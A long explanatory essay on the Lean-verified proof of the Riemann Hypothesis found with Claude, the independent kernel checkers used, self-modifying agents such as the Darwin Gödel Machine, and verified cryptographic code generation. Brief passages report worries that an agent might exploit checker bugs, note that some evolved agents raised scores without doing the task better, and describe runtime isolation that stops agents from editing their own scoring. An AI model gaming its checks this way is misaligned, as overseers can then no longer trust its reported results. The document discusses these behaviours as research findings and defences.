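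The positions of these zeros determine how closely a formula can estimate the number of primes. Below a trillion, the standard formula gives about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). The hypothesis implies that, for any number $x$ above about 2,700, the error in the estimate of primes below $x$ is less than $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/(8\pi)$. This limit is about 1.1 million for a trillion, and it also applies to numbers far too large to check by counting.

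On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He released a four-page note and a Lean library. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. Reading the library at one line a second, without a break, would take 201 days, so the communities' confidence comes from mechanical checks.

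### What the checks covered

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* lists them: is the statement the right one, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The joint statement answers each in turn.

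The statement was already in Mathlib. With its conditions rearranged, it is equivalent to this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at $s$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Alpöge didn't write the statement himself, which helps because someone who writes both a statement and its proof can make the statement too easy to prove, by accident or on purpose.

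Even a familiar-looking statement can mean the wrong thing if a definition underneath it has changed. Here is an example:

```lean
def fakeZeta (s : ℂ) : ℂ := 1

theorem fake_hypothesis :
    ∀ s : ℂ, fakeZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2 := by
  intro s h
  simp [fakeZeta] at h
```

This is a valid proof, because a function that always equals 1 has no zeros. If its author had called the function `riemannZeta`, a careless reader might have mistaken the theorem for the Riemann Hypothesis. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis without proving it. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matches the statement in that file.

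MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published detailed results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the 8,322 Mathlib files he used matched the official copies byte for byte. HeadTopics reports that he also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check the definition of the hypothesis for the same reason that it helps to define "in order" twice for a sorting program.

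Sutherland also listed the axioms behind the proof and found only Lean's three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. The third makes objects that have been grouped together count as equal. An unfinished lemma would have added a fourth, called `sorryAx`, as Lean's reference manual explains.

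Finally, several programs checked the proof itself. They worked from an exported copy, about 62 GB of inert data, because Lean source code can run commands while it compiles, and malicious code could interfere with the check. By the evening of 20 November, a checker called nanoda had accepted the export in 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, had accepted all the compiled files one by one, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. Lean's official kernel was still checking the export then, but the joint statement lists it among the checkers that had finished by the next day.

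A proof of this length would be almost worthless without such checks. Even if only one line in a million contained a mistake, the proof would have about 17, and any of them could invalidate the result.

### con-leche and con-ron

Agreement between independent checkers is less reassuring than it used to be, because AI models have become good at finding bugs in the checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, cites two August reports of bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner of Lean FRO writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

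Breitner wanted a checker that came with a proof that it would never accept a false theorem. On 30 July he began with a less ambitious one that would justify each of its steps in set theory, so that people could trust a particular proof it accepted without having to trust the checker in general. Claude wrote the code. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

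con-leche has one general proof instead, which covers everything it will ever accept. (Milawa's proofs of fidelity save work in the same way.) According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner.

The proof gives everything in Lean a meaning in set theory. Roughly, each type becomes a set. A statement such as `a = b` becomes a set with one element if `a` and `b` are the same, and no elements if they differ. A proof of the statement has to be an element of that set. So if con-leche accepts a proof of `a = b`, the set can't be empty, and `a` and `b` must be the same. The statement `0 = 1` becomes the empty set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

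This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. But the argument is about con-leche's source code, and a computer runs a compiled version. A bug in Lean's compiler or its large-number library could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a checker written in the programming language Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust to make both checkers give a wrong answer, which is very unlikely.

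The first attempt to run these two on Alpöge's proof failed because the versions that came with the latest release of Lean didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. The failure didn't mean they had found an error, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof. The joint statement also lists con-ron among the checkers used, presumably in a newer version too.

Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust the set theory, Mathlib's definition, the compilers and the hardware. They might also worry that Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and that Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks. But nanoda and lean4lean are separate projects, and dozens of people compiled the library and got the same exported file. Anyone with a large machine and about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check in a few minutes. Xataka quotes Sutherland as saying the chance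 that something is wrong is approximately zero, which seems reasonable.

### The generalised versions

The communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library has four other main theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble the zeta function, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. One example is

$$1-\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{5^s}-\frac{1}{7^s}+\dots$$

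Its zeros determine how evenly the odd primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 13, and those that leave a remainder of 3, such as 7. Sutherland's checks also covered this theorem, but the joint statement does not confirm the theorem's wording.

Alpöge calls this the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but some mathematicians use that name for a much broader conjecture about other L-functions, which the proof does not cover. His note also mentions an Extended Riemann Hypothesis, which he expects to follow "with more time".

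### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October, six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719.) Many have Lean proofs, but The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the unformalised results could contain errors, and mathematicians have to check those results by reading them.

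A Lean proof removes that work, but people can still argue about what it proves. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Members of the Lean community checked the code with their own checkers, and it passed. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question.

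There was a similar dispute over OpenAI's claim to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the required properties. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes this weak form. If Woit is right, the Lean proof can be flawless and still not solve that part of the problem.

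The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually good case for formal proof, because its statement is short and people had agreed on it before Claude produced a proof. Much of mathematics and most software requirements are harder to specify in advance.

### Understanding the proof

Alpöge wrote that he had tried to turn the proof into ordinary mathematical prose and "hit 250,000+ pages". He published only the Lean code because he thought it would be inappropriate to release so much unreadable text. Several mathematicians were unhappy about this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the release doesn't answer it.

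Some of the idea is public, though. It starts from an easier counterpart of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians proved this counterpart long ago. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 points.

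The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and anything similar is hard to find for whole numbers. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the note, the new proof replaces the multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation of the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

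The eventual human version could be far shorter than 250,000 pages. Mehta describes how AI agents at the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. At the same rate, Alpöge's library would correspond to about 8,300 pages. This comparison is rough, and a new idea might shorten the argument much more.

On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require that a solution be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before late 2028.

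### What Alpöge contributed

The proof is strong evidence that a language model, an expert and a proof checker can together solve a problem that generations of mathematicians could not. It also came sooner than expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested only a month earlier that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

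It's much less clear how well Claude would have done alone. Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes his account of the next step, "I guided us to the right situation analogous to that toy setting". He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him after that.

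Alpöge credits Claude with the especially important step of making the chain of theta lifts about $\sqrt{X}$ long, where $X$ is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. He also admits to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So Claude probably supplied more than technical help. But this is Alpöge's own account, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and published it the day after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic declined to comment, and the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used.

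Claude needed much less direction for another large proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how it produced a complete Lean proof of that theorem in 11 days in August. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, according to Anthropic's technical note. However, Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the theorem was already known to be true and Claude had a route to follow. Alpöge's most valuable contribution to the Riemann Hypothesis proof may have been choosing a route.

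A direct test would be to give the model the hypothesis several times without his suggestions, using a version trained before he published them. Other number theorists could try to steer the model towards a different open problem. Their failures would be as informative as their successes, since we can't learn from one famous proof how often this way of working succeeds.

### Does it help the next model?

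Knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't make an AI system more capable. Some algorithms do rely on it. Miller's test for prime numbers, for instance, is fast and always gives the right answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. The new proof establishes that condition, but programmers could already use the test, and the proof doesn't make it faster.

The Lean code might be more useful, either as a library or as training data. A prover could reuse its lemmas, but only if they are general enough, and a lack of generality was the problem with LEGO-Prover's library. Developers could also train a model on the proof, as AlphaProof trains on the proofs it finds. The proof contains a huge amount of checked mathematics, but it all leads to a handful of theorems, and much of it may be repetitive. Neither the joint statement nor Sutherland's results measure any effect on a model.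 To measure it, developers could train one copy of a model on this library and another on the same amount of other Lean code, then compare them on unrelated problems.

The checking software provides better evidence of a loop. Claude wrote con-leche, which then helped to verify a proof that Claude had helped to find. Con-leche needed about 25 minutes less than nanoda, which is a small gain compared with the work on the proof. The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from 6 October to 16 November. A faster checker could matter more in a training loop that checks millions of attempts, or as proofs grow. De Moura reports proposals for Lean libraries of over a billion lines, and warns that the present way of using external checkers won't scale to them. A billion lines would produce an export of about 3.5 terabytes at the same size per line as Alpöge's proof.

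## Agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and a Lean prover

Claude wrote con-leche, a new kind of checker for Lean, but it was Joachim Breitner who decided that Lean needed one. An agent that improves itself has to choose its own changes, and it needs a way to tell whether each one helped. A Gödel machine would require a proof that the change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead. Its agent edits its own code, and the system tries the edited version on programming tasks. Researchers have since applied this approach to agents that prove theorems in Lean. Lean can guarantee that every proof it accepts from such an agent is valid, but not that the latest agent is better than the one before.

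### An archive of agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program around it. The program gives the model one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files. The model's weights never change, so any improvement has to come from the workflow. In simplified form:

```text
archive = [starting agent]
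repeat 80 times:
    choose a parent from the archive
    use the logs of the parent's test runs to propose a new feature
    the parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code
    if the copy runs and can still edit code:
        record its test score and add it to the archive
```

When the system chooses a parent, it favours agents with high scores and few children (edited copies of the agent). Roughly, an agent with score $q$ and $n$ children gets a weight of $q/(1+n)$. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children gets 0.05, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.30, so the system is six times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This is useful because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. The best agent in one run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

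Zhang and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench, which consists of problems to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has smaller exercises in several programming languages. Each new agent tries 10 tasks, and those that show basic ability try 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest then try another 140. Even with fewer tests for weaker agents, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a significant amount in model fees.

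### What the scores show

The SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the score on 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The best agent scored lower, at 30.7%, when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the full Polyglot benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.2% on the full benchmark, almost the same as on the 50 tasks, so those tasks weren't noticeably easier.

Luck in the selection probably explains much of the difference between 38.0% and 30.7%. Suppose 80 equally good agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task. On a 50-task test they will average 40%, but the best will probably score about 56%. The system would pick that agent, which would then score about 40% on new tasks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), a later system, evolves its Polyglot agents on only ten tasks, which leaves most of the benchmark for a fairer test.

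Many of the changes were ones a human engineer might make. The agents learned to view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, instead of handling the whole file each time. They also made several attempts at a task and used another language model call to choose the best. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked.

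These features often helped in new settings. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. So the evolved workflow can help models other than the one used during evolution, but how much it helps depends on the model. Some variants also raised their score without doing the task better.

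Zhang and colleagues tested whether earlier gains helped with later ones by running a version in which the starting agent made every edit. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. The comparison is close to a direct test of recursion, because both versions use the same model and differ only in whether improved agents do the editing. The full system also beat a version with no archive, in which each edit had to build on the latest working agent and a bad edit made further progress harder.

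### Hyperagents: editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that as an agent gets better at programming tasks, it also gets better at editing its own program. This is reasonable for a coding agent, but an agent that wrote better poems wouldn't necessarily write better code. People wrote the procedure that turned test logs into instructions for the next change, and no agent could alter it.

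*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. Both are very simple at first. The task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent receives the code, the earlier test results, the number of rounds left and an instruction to change any part of the code.

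On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also improved at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing reward functions for robots, and these gains carried over to held-out tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine did much worse on these tasks unless people customised it. The meta agents added a persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions.

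The best evidence for recursion comes from a transfer experiment. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent. So the system had become better at making improvements, in a way that didn't depend on the tasks it had practised.

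The experiments kept the language model and the evaluation fixed, and the main ones also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues accept that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Letting agents edit the evaluation would remove another limit, but an agent could then raise its score by changing how the system calculates it.

### A Lean prover that edits its workflow

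Li, Wu and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh applied these ideas to theorem proving in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026). Their agent can edit its prompts, its tools, its proof workflow and the code that decides on further edits. It can't edit the runtime, a separate program that runs Lean, keeps the scores and manages the practice problems.

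The runtime ignores anything the agent reports about its own success. It attaches the agent's proof to the original theorem and checks the result in Lean. It rejects unfinished proofs and proofs with extra top-level commands, which an agent could use to substitute an easier theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process, and the runtime protects its own files. These precautions matter because an agent under pressure to raise its score is editing code next to the code that calculates that score.

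DeepSeek V4 Pro both wrote the proofs and edited the workflow, with its weights fixed. The seed, or starting agent, made one attempt at each theorem, had Lean check it and stopped. Evolution ran for 15 generations, with up to three new agents in each. The agents practised on 76 active tasks, initially 27 very easy lemmas, 46 problems from the validation half of miniF2F and 3 from PutnamBench. The seed solved 28 of them. Li and colleagues held out 244 other miniF2F problems for testing.

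The active tasks became harder as the agents improved. As with AlphaProof's training problems, tasks that every agent fails or every agent solves are of little use. After each generation, if the champion (the agent with the highest score) had solved more than 30% of the active tasks, the system retired up to six tasks that every agent in that generation had solved. The replacements came from the same level of difficulty, or from the next level if the champion had solved at least 70% of the current level.

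Harder tasks make raw scores difficult to compare, so the system also tested the champion on the new set and updated a difficulty coefficient:

$$c_{\mathrm{new}} = c_{\mathrm{old}} \times \frac{\text{champion's score on the old tasks}}{\text{champion's score on the new tasks}}$$

Suppose the coefficient is 1, and the champion scores 50% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones. The coefficient becomes 1.25, so a later agent that scores 44% on the new tasks gets an adjusted score of 55%. Because the method depends heavily on one agent's results, all later agents look better than they are if the champion does badly on the new tasks by chance, and these errors multiply from one generation to the next. By the end of the run, the coefficient had reached 3.17.

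### From 12.7% to 45.1%

The seed solved 31 of the held-out problems (12.7%). The best agent from the run with rising difficulty, which came from generation 15, solved 110 (45.1%). Li and colleagues also tested the two highest-scoring agents from a separate run that used the same 76 tasks throughout, and these solved 32.0% and 26.6%.

Progress was uneven. An agent from generation 2 had already solved 38.9%, achieving about four-fifths of the total gain. The champion of generation 9 solved only 11.9%, less than the seed, although its adjusted score on the active tasks was well above the seed's. In generation 13 an agent solved 40.6%. All the proofs that counted towards these scores were valid. Lean had therefore checked them correctly, but the system still chose a champion that was worse than the seed.

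The comparison between rising and fixed difficulty is weak because Li and colleagues ran each version once. They also report the best of nine tested agents from the rising-difficulty run but the best of two from the fixed run, which gives the rising run more chances of a high score by luck. They argue that a fixed set of tasks stops rewarding new abilities once agents have mastered the easy tasks. This is plausible, but it can't explain why the generation 2 agent beat both agents from the fixed run, because at most a dozen of the 76 tasks could have changed by then. Much of the difference between the runs may therefore come from chance differences in their early edits.

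The most successful workflow was simple. It wrote a complete proof, ran Lean, and used the error messages to try again a limited number of times. Many errors came from lemmas that the model had invented, so the agents built tools to check names before using them. In Lean, such a check can be very short:

```lean
#check Nat.gcd_dvd_left      -- exists, so Lean prints its statement
#check Nat.gcd_left_divides  -- an invented name, so Lean reports an error
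```

More attempts didn't always help. One agent allowed 20 to 25 attempts per problem, which filled its prompts with old errors, and it solved only 3 of the 76 tasks. Other agents tried to break a theorem into lemmas, prove each one and combine them. They often proved some of the lemmas but couldn't combine them into a complete proof. The system gave no credit for unfinished theorems, so these agents usually did worse than ones with a plain repair loop.

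This probably kept the system from finding a much better workflow. Goedel-Architect, which people designed, plans a proof as a network of definitions and lemmas and revises the plan as it goes. According to Li and colleagues, it solves 99.2% of the same test problems. It uses a different language model, so the workflow may account for only part of the gap, but the self-modifying agent hasn't caught up with human designers. It would help to compare the agent with a simple hand-written repair loop that uses the same model and time limits. A repair loop is an obvious improvement to a seed that gets a single attempt, and adding one might account for most of the agent's progress.

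Li and colleagues changed the tasks' difficulty but kept the standard of success fixed. They contrast this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026), in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. That design is for work with no fixed right answer, where a criterion people wrote in advance may prove inadequate. But it makes progress harder to measure, because if an agent's score rises after the evaluator changes, the agent may have improved or the evaluator may have become more lenient. A Lean proof doesn't have this problem, since the theorem means the same thing in every generation.

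### Investigating a failure before fixing it

Self-editing agents also waste a lot of effort. For example, a workflow might look up 10 lemmas before each proof and fail because it misses the one it needs. The agent increases the number to 20, but then the text is too long for the model. It reduces the number to 15, misses the lemma again, and tries 18. None of these changes can fix the underlying fault, which is that the search ranks the useful lemma too low.

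In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026) use this example to explain why an agent should sometimes investigate before making another change. They examined 134 attempts to improve Lean workflows across five runs. In 86, the agent applied a fix without explaining how the workflow had caused the failure. In 29, it proposed an explanation but didn't test it. It ran a diagnostic check in only 15.

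Their method, SO-RSI, adds investigation to an ordinary editing loop. A detector looks for a recurring failure, two conflicting edits, or a result that contradicts the agent's prediction. When it finds one, the agent proposes causes and runs a small experiment to test them. In the lemma example, it could check how highly the search ranked the missing lemma in the failed cases. The agent uses the findings to decide what to change and keeps them in memory for later rounds.

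Jiang and colleagues compared this with the same loop without the investigations. In both, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol edited the workflows, and an older model, GPT-5.4, used them to solve problems. Each run lasted 24 hours, including the time spent on investigations. The agents had 92 practice problems and 48 held-out ones for Lean, and 113 practice problems and 46 held-out ones for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The table gives average success rates on the held-out problems over three runs.

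| Version | Lean | Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting workflow | 29.4% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary editing loop | 49.4% | 33.4% |
| SO-RSI | 71.2% | 59.2% |
| SO-RSI without diagnostic experiments | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| SO-RSI without memory | 60.9% | 36.7% |

Investigation added about 22 points on Lean and 26 on Verus. The diagnostic experiments seem essential for Verus, because without them the method did no better than the ordinary loop. This makes sense, since a language model can easily produce a convincing but wrong explanation of a failure. These results are stronger evidence than the Pittsburgh comparison because each version was run three times and the control had the same amount of time.

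Some of the figures are puzzling, though. A workflow that solves 14 of 48 problems scores 29.2%, and one that solves 15 scores 31.3%, so neither a single test nor an average of three could produce the reported 29.4%. The paper also reports 3,223 investigations in the three Lean runs, or one every 80 seconds, whereas the five runs in its earlier analysis averaged 27 attempted changes each. These discrepancies are too small, or too indirect, to explain a 22-point difference, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiment independently before relying on the exact numbers.

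Despite the paper's title, the loop is only slightly recursive. GPT-5.6 Sol follows a human-designed method to edit the workflow that GPT-5.4 uses to solve problems. Making that workflow better at proving theorems doesn't make GPT-5.6 Sol a better editor. The memory does help with later edits, and removing it lowered results by 10 points on Lean and 22 on Verus. But it accumulates knowledge about one workflow, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether it would help with another. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop is more direct because each improved agent can then edit its own code.

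### A valid proof and a better agent

A checker is sound for a task if it accepts only correct answers. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) points out that if a sound checker and the rules for submitting answers stay fixed, every accepted answer is correct, however the agent changes.

A fixed checker and fixed rules also limit what the agent can achieve. Lu demonstrates this with small programs that combine eight true-or-false inputs using seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The gates form a tree in which four read the inputs, two combine those results, and one produces the output. All seven start as AND. An agent allowed to change only the four that read the inputs can build 81 different functions, while one allowed to change all seven can build 2,187.

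The agent has to find a program that matches a hidden function. If it tries candidates blindly, with permission to change every gate, it needs 1,094 checks on average. If the checker responds to each wrong candidate with an input on which that candidate fails, the agent can skip every other candidate that fails on the same input, and it needs about 10 checks. This reduces the number of checks about a hundredfold, but the agent can still solve only the same 2,187 problems as before.

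Better search can't overcome the restriction to the lowest gates. Suppose the target is "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are all true". When the first four are true and the last four are false, the program should output true. But the top gate is still AND, so the program outputs true only if both halves of the tree do. The second half always outputs false here, because its inputs are all false and AND, OR and XOR all turn two false inputs into a false output. The program therefore gives the wrong answer whatever the agent does to the lower gates, and the agent needs a new permission to solve this problem.

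The experiment involves no language model, but the distinction also applies to the Pittsburgh agents. Lean and the rules for submitting proofs stayed the same for all 15 generations. The rise from 12.7% to 45.1% therefore came from better search, and no new theorem became provable. Milawa's higher levels had the same limitation, which isn't serious in mathematics, where most of the difficulty is finding proofs.

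Neither kind of guarantee establishes that a new agent is better than the old one. For that, Lu gives a separate rule based on tests. Give both agents the same $m$ fresh tasks, and let $\bar Y$ be the new agent's average score minus the old agent's. Adopt the new agent only if

$$\bar Y > \tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the improvement the designers require, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability of adopting an agent that falls short of it. The allowance $b$ covers any difference between the tests and the agent's real work. If the test score rises whenever the real work gets worse, more testing only makes the designers more confident in the wrong answer. The designers cannot calculate the right value of $b$ from a formula, because it depends on how well the tests represent the real work.

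In the most favourable case, where $\tau$ and $b$ are both zero and $\delta$ is 5%, the new agent has to win by 15.7 points on 244 tasks. The generation 15 agent beat the seed by 32.4 points, so that gain looks real, even with a stricter threshold to account for testing nine agents. Its lead over the generation 2 agent was only 6.2 points, or 15 problems. The rule is very cautious, but that lead would be unconvincing by ordinary statistical standards too, particularly for the best of nine agents. It's therefore unclear whether the last 13 generations improved the agent at all.

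A guarantee for a whole series of changes requires many more tasks. Suppose a system considers 80 changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and its designers want at most a 5% chance of making any bad choice. Lu's rule would need about 5,900 fresh tasks per change to accept a measured gain of 5 points, or roughly 470,000 tasks in total. Sharper statistical methods could reduce this number, but 60 tasks per agent would still be far too few.

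The tasks also have to be new each time, and keeping them secret isn't enough. Suppose the secret test is one task chosen at random from 80, and there are 80 agents, each able to solve only a different one of those tasks. Each agent has a 1 in 80 chance of passing. But if the system tries them all on the same test, one is certain to pass, though it is no better than the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a milder form of this problem, since it repeatedly uses the same benchmark tasks to choose between agents.

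A sound checker does make it easy to avoid losing abilities. The system can keep the old workflow and run it whenever the new one fails to produce a proof that Lean accepts. The combination should solve every problem that either workflow could solve alone, though this isn't quite certain because a language model may fail at something it managed before. Running both workflows takes extra time on the hardest problems. This is harder to do in ordinary programming. On Polyglot, for example, the agent never sees the results of the official tests, so it may not detect that its new answer is wrong and that it should go back to the old workflow.

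## Verified compilers and programs written to a specification

An agent that writes ordinary code often can't tell whether its code is right. Checking is easier when the goal is only to speed up an existing program. The old program serves as the specification, because the new one must give the same output for every input. A proof assistant can check that the outputs match, and a timer can measure the speedup. Encryption software has used this approach for years, and a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can apply it to itself. For a program that does something new, somebody has to write the specification first.

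### Fiat Cryptography: one proof for many programs

When a browser connects to a secure website, it multiplies large numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the product by a prime, often 2²⁵⁵ − 19. An ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the program splits each number into pieces called limbs.

Division is slow, but a program can find the remainder without it. For example, 100 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 99, so the remainder of 4,321 is 43 + 21 = 64. In the same way, 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so the program can multiply everything above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and add it to the rest. Fast programs use five limbs of 51 bits and leave 13 bits of each word empty. Since 5 × 51 = 255, the part to be multiplied by 19 starts exactly where a new limb would.

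Experts used to write code for cryptographic arithmetic by hand for each prime and each type of processor. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2020) describes Fiat Cryptography, a system that generates the code along with a proof. In a talk about the project, Erbsen and colleagues gave an example of what can go wrong without a proof. Comments in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, incorrectly stated that certain calculations could not overflow, and the first attempt to fix the code was also wrong.

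Fiat Cryptography starts with general templates for arithmetic, which its developers proved correct in Rocq. A user supplies the prime and the processor's word size, and a domain-specific compiler turns the template into simple code. For example, the template for addition works on lists of any length. If each number has three limbs, the compiler removes the lists and produces code equivalent to this:

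```text
sum1 = x1 + y1
sum2 = x2 + y2
sum3 = x3 + y3
return sum1, sum2, sum3
```

It then works out how large each result can be. If `x1` and `y1` are each at most 2³¹, then `sum1` can reach 2³², which is just too big for a 32-bit variable, so the compiler gives it 64 bits. If `x2` is at most 2³¹ and `y2` at most 2³⁰, then `sum2` fits in 32 bits.

The developers proved each stage of the compiler correct once, so a new prime needs no new proof. Erbsen and colleagues had used the system for 80 primes by 2019. The specification is also very short. For addition, it requires the result to equal $(x+y) \bmod p$. Users still have to trust Rocq's checker, the C compiler, and a simple program that prints the result as C code.

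On one Intel processor, the generated code took about 152,000 cycles for a standard operation with this prime. The best-known hand-written C code took 168,500, but the fastest hand-written assembly (a readable form of machine code) in the comparison took only 121,400. Google adopted the generated code for its encryption library, and Erbsen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about half of all secure connections from web browsers used it. *Fiat Cryptography*, an undated set of slides from the project, puts the share at "probably over 95%".

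### CryptOpt: random changes and a verified check

In 2023, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, in *CryptOpt*, replaced the ordinary C compiler with a random search for faster assembly code. In simplified form:

```text
code = a random correct translation of the program
repeat until the budget runs out:
    new = code with one instruction replaced or moved
    time both versions on the actual processor
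    if new is not slower, code = new
accept code only if the checker finds it equivalent to the program
```

The search makes several random starts and continues with the most promising one. It measures speed instead of predicting it because speed depends on details of modern processors that manufacturers don't always document. When a new processor comes out, the developers can run the search again.

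The checker expresses what the assembly code computes as a formula in the inputs, then rewrites the formula in a standard form. Suppose the original program computes (a + b) + c and the assembly code computes c + (b + a). The checker numbers the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and records both formulas as "the sum of 0, 1 and 2", so they match. It rejects anything it can't match, which may include some correct programs. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq that every program it accepts is equivalent to the original, so a bug in the search can't make the checker accept a wrong program.

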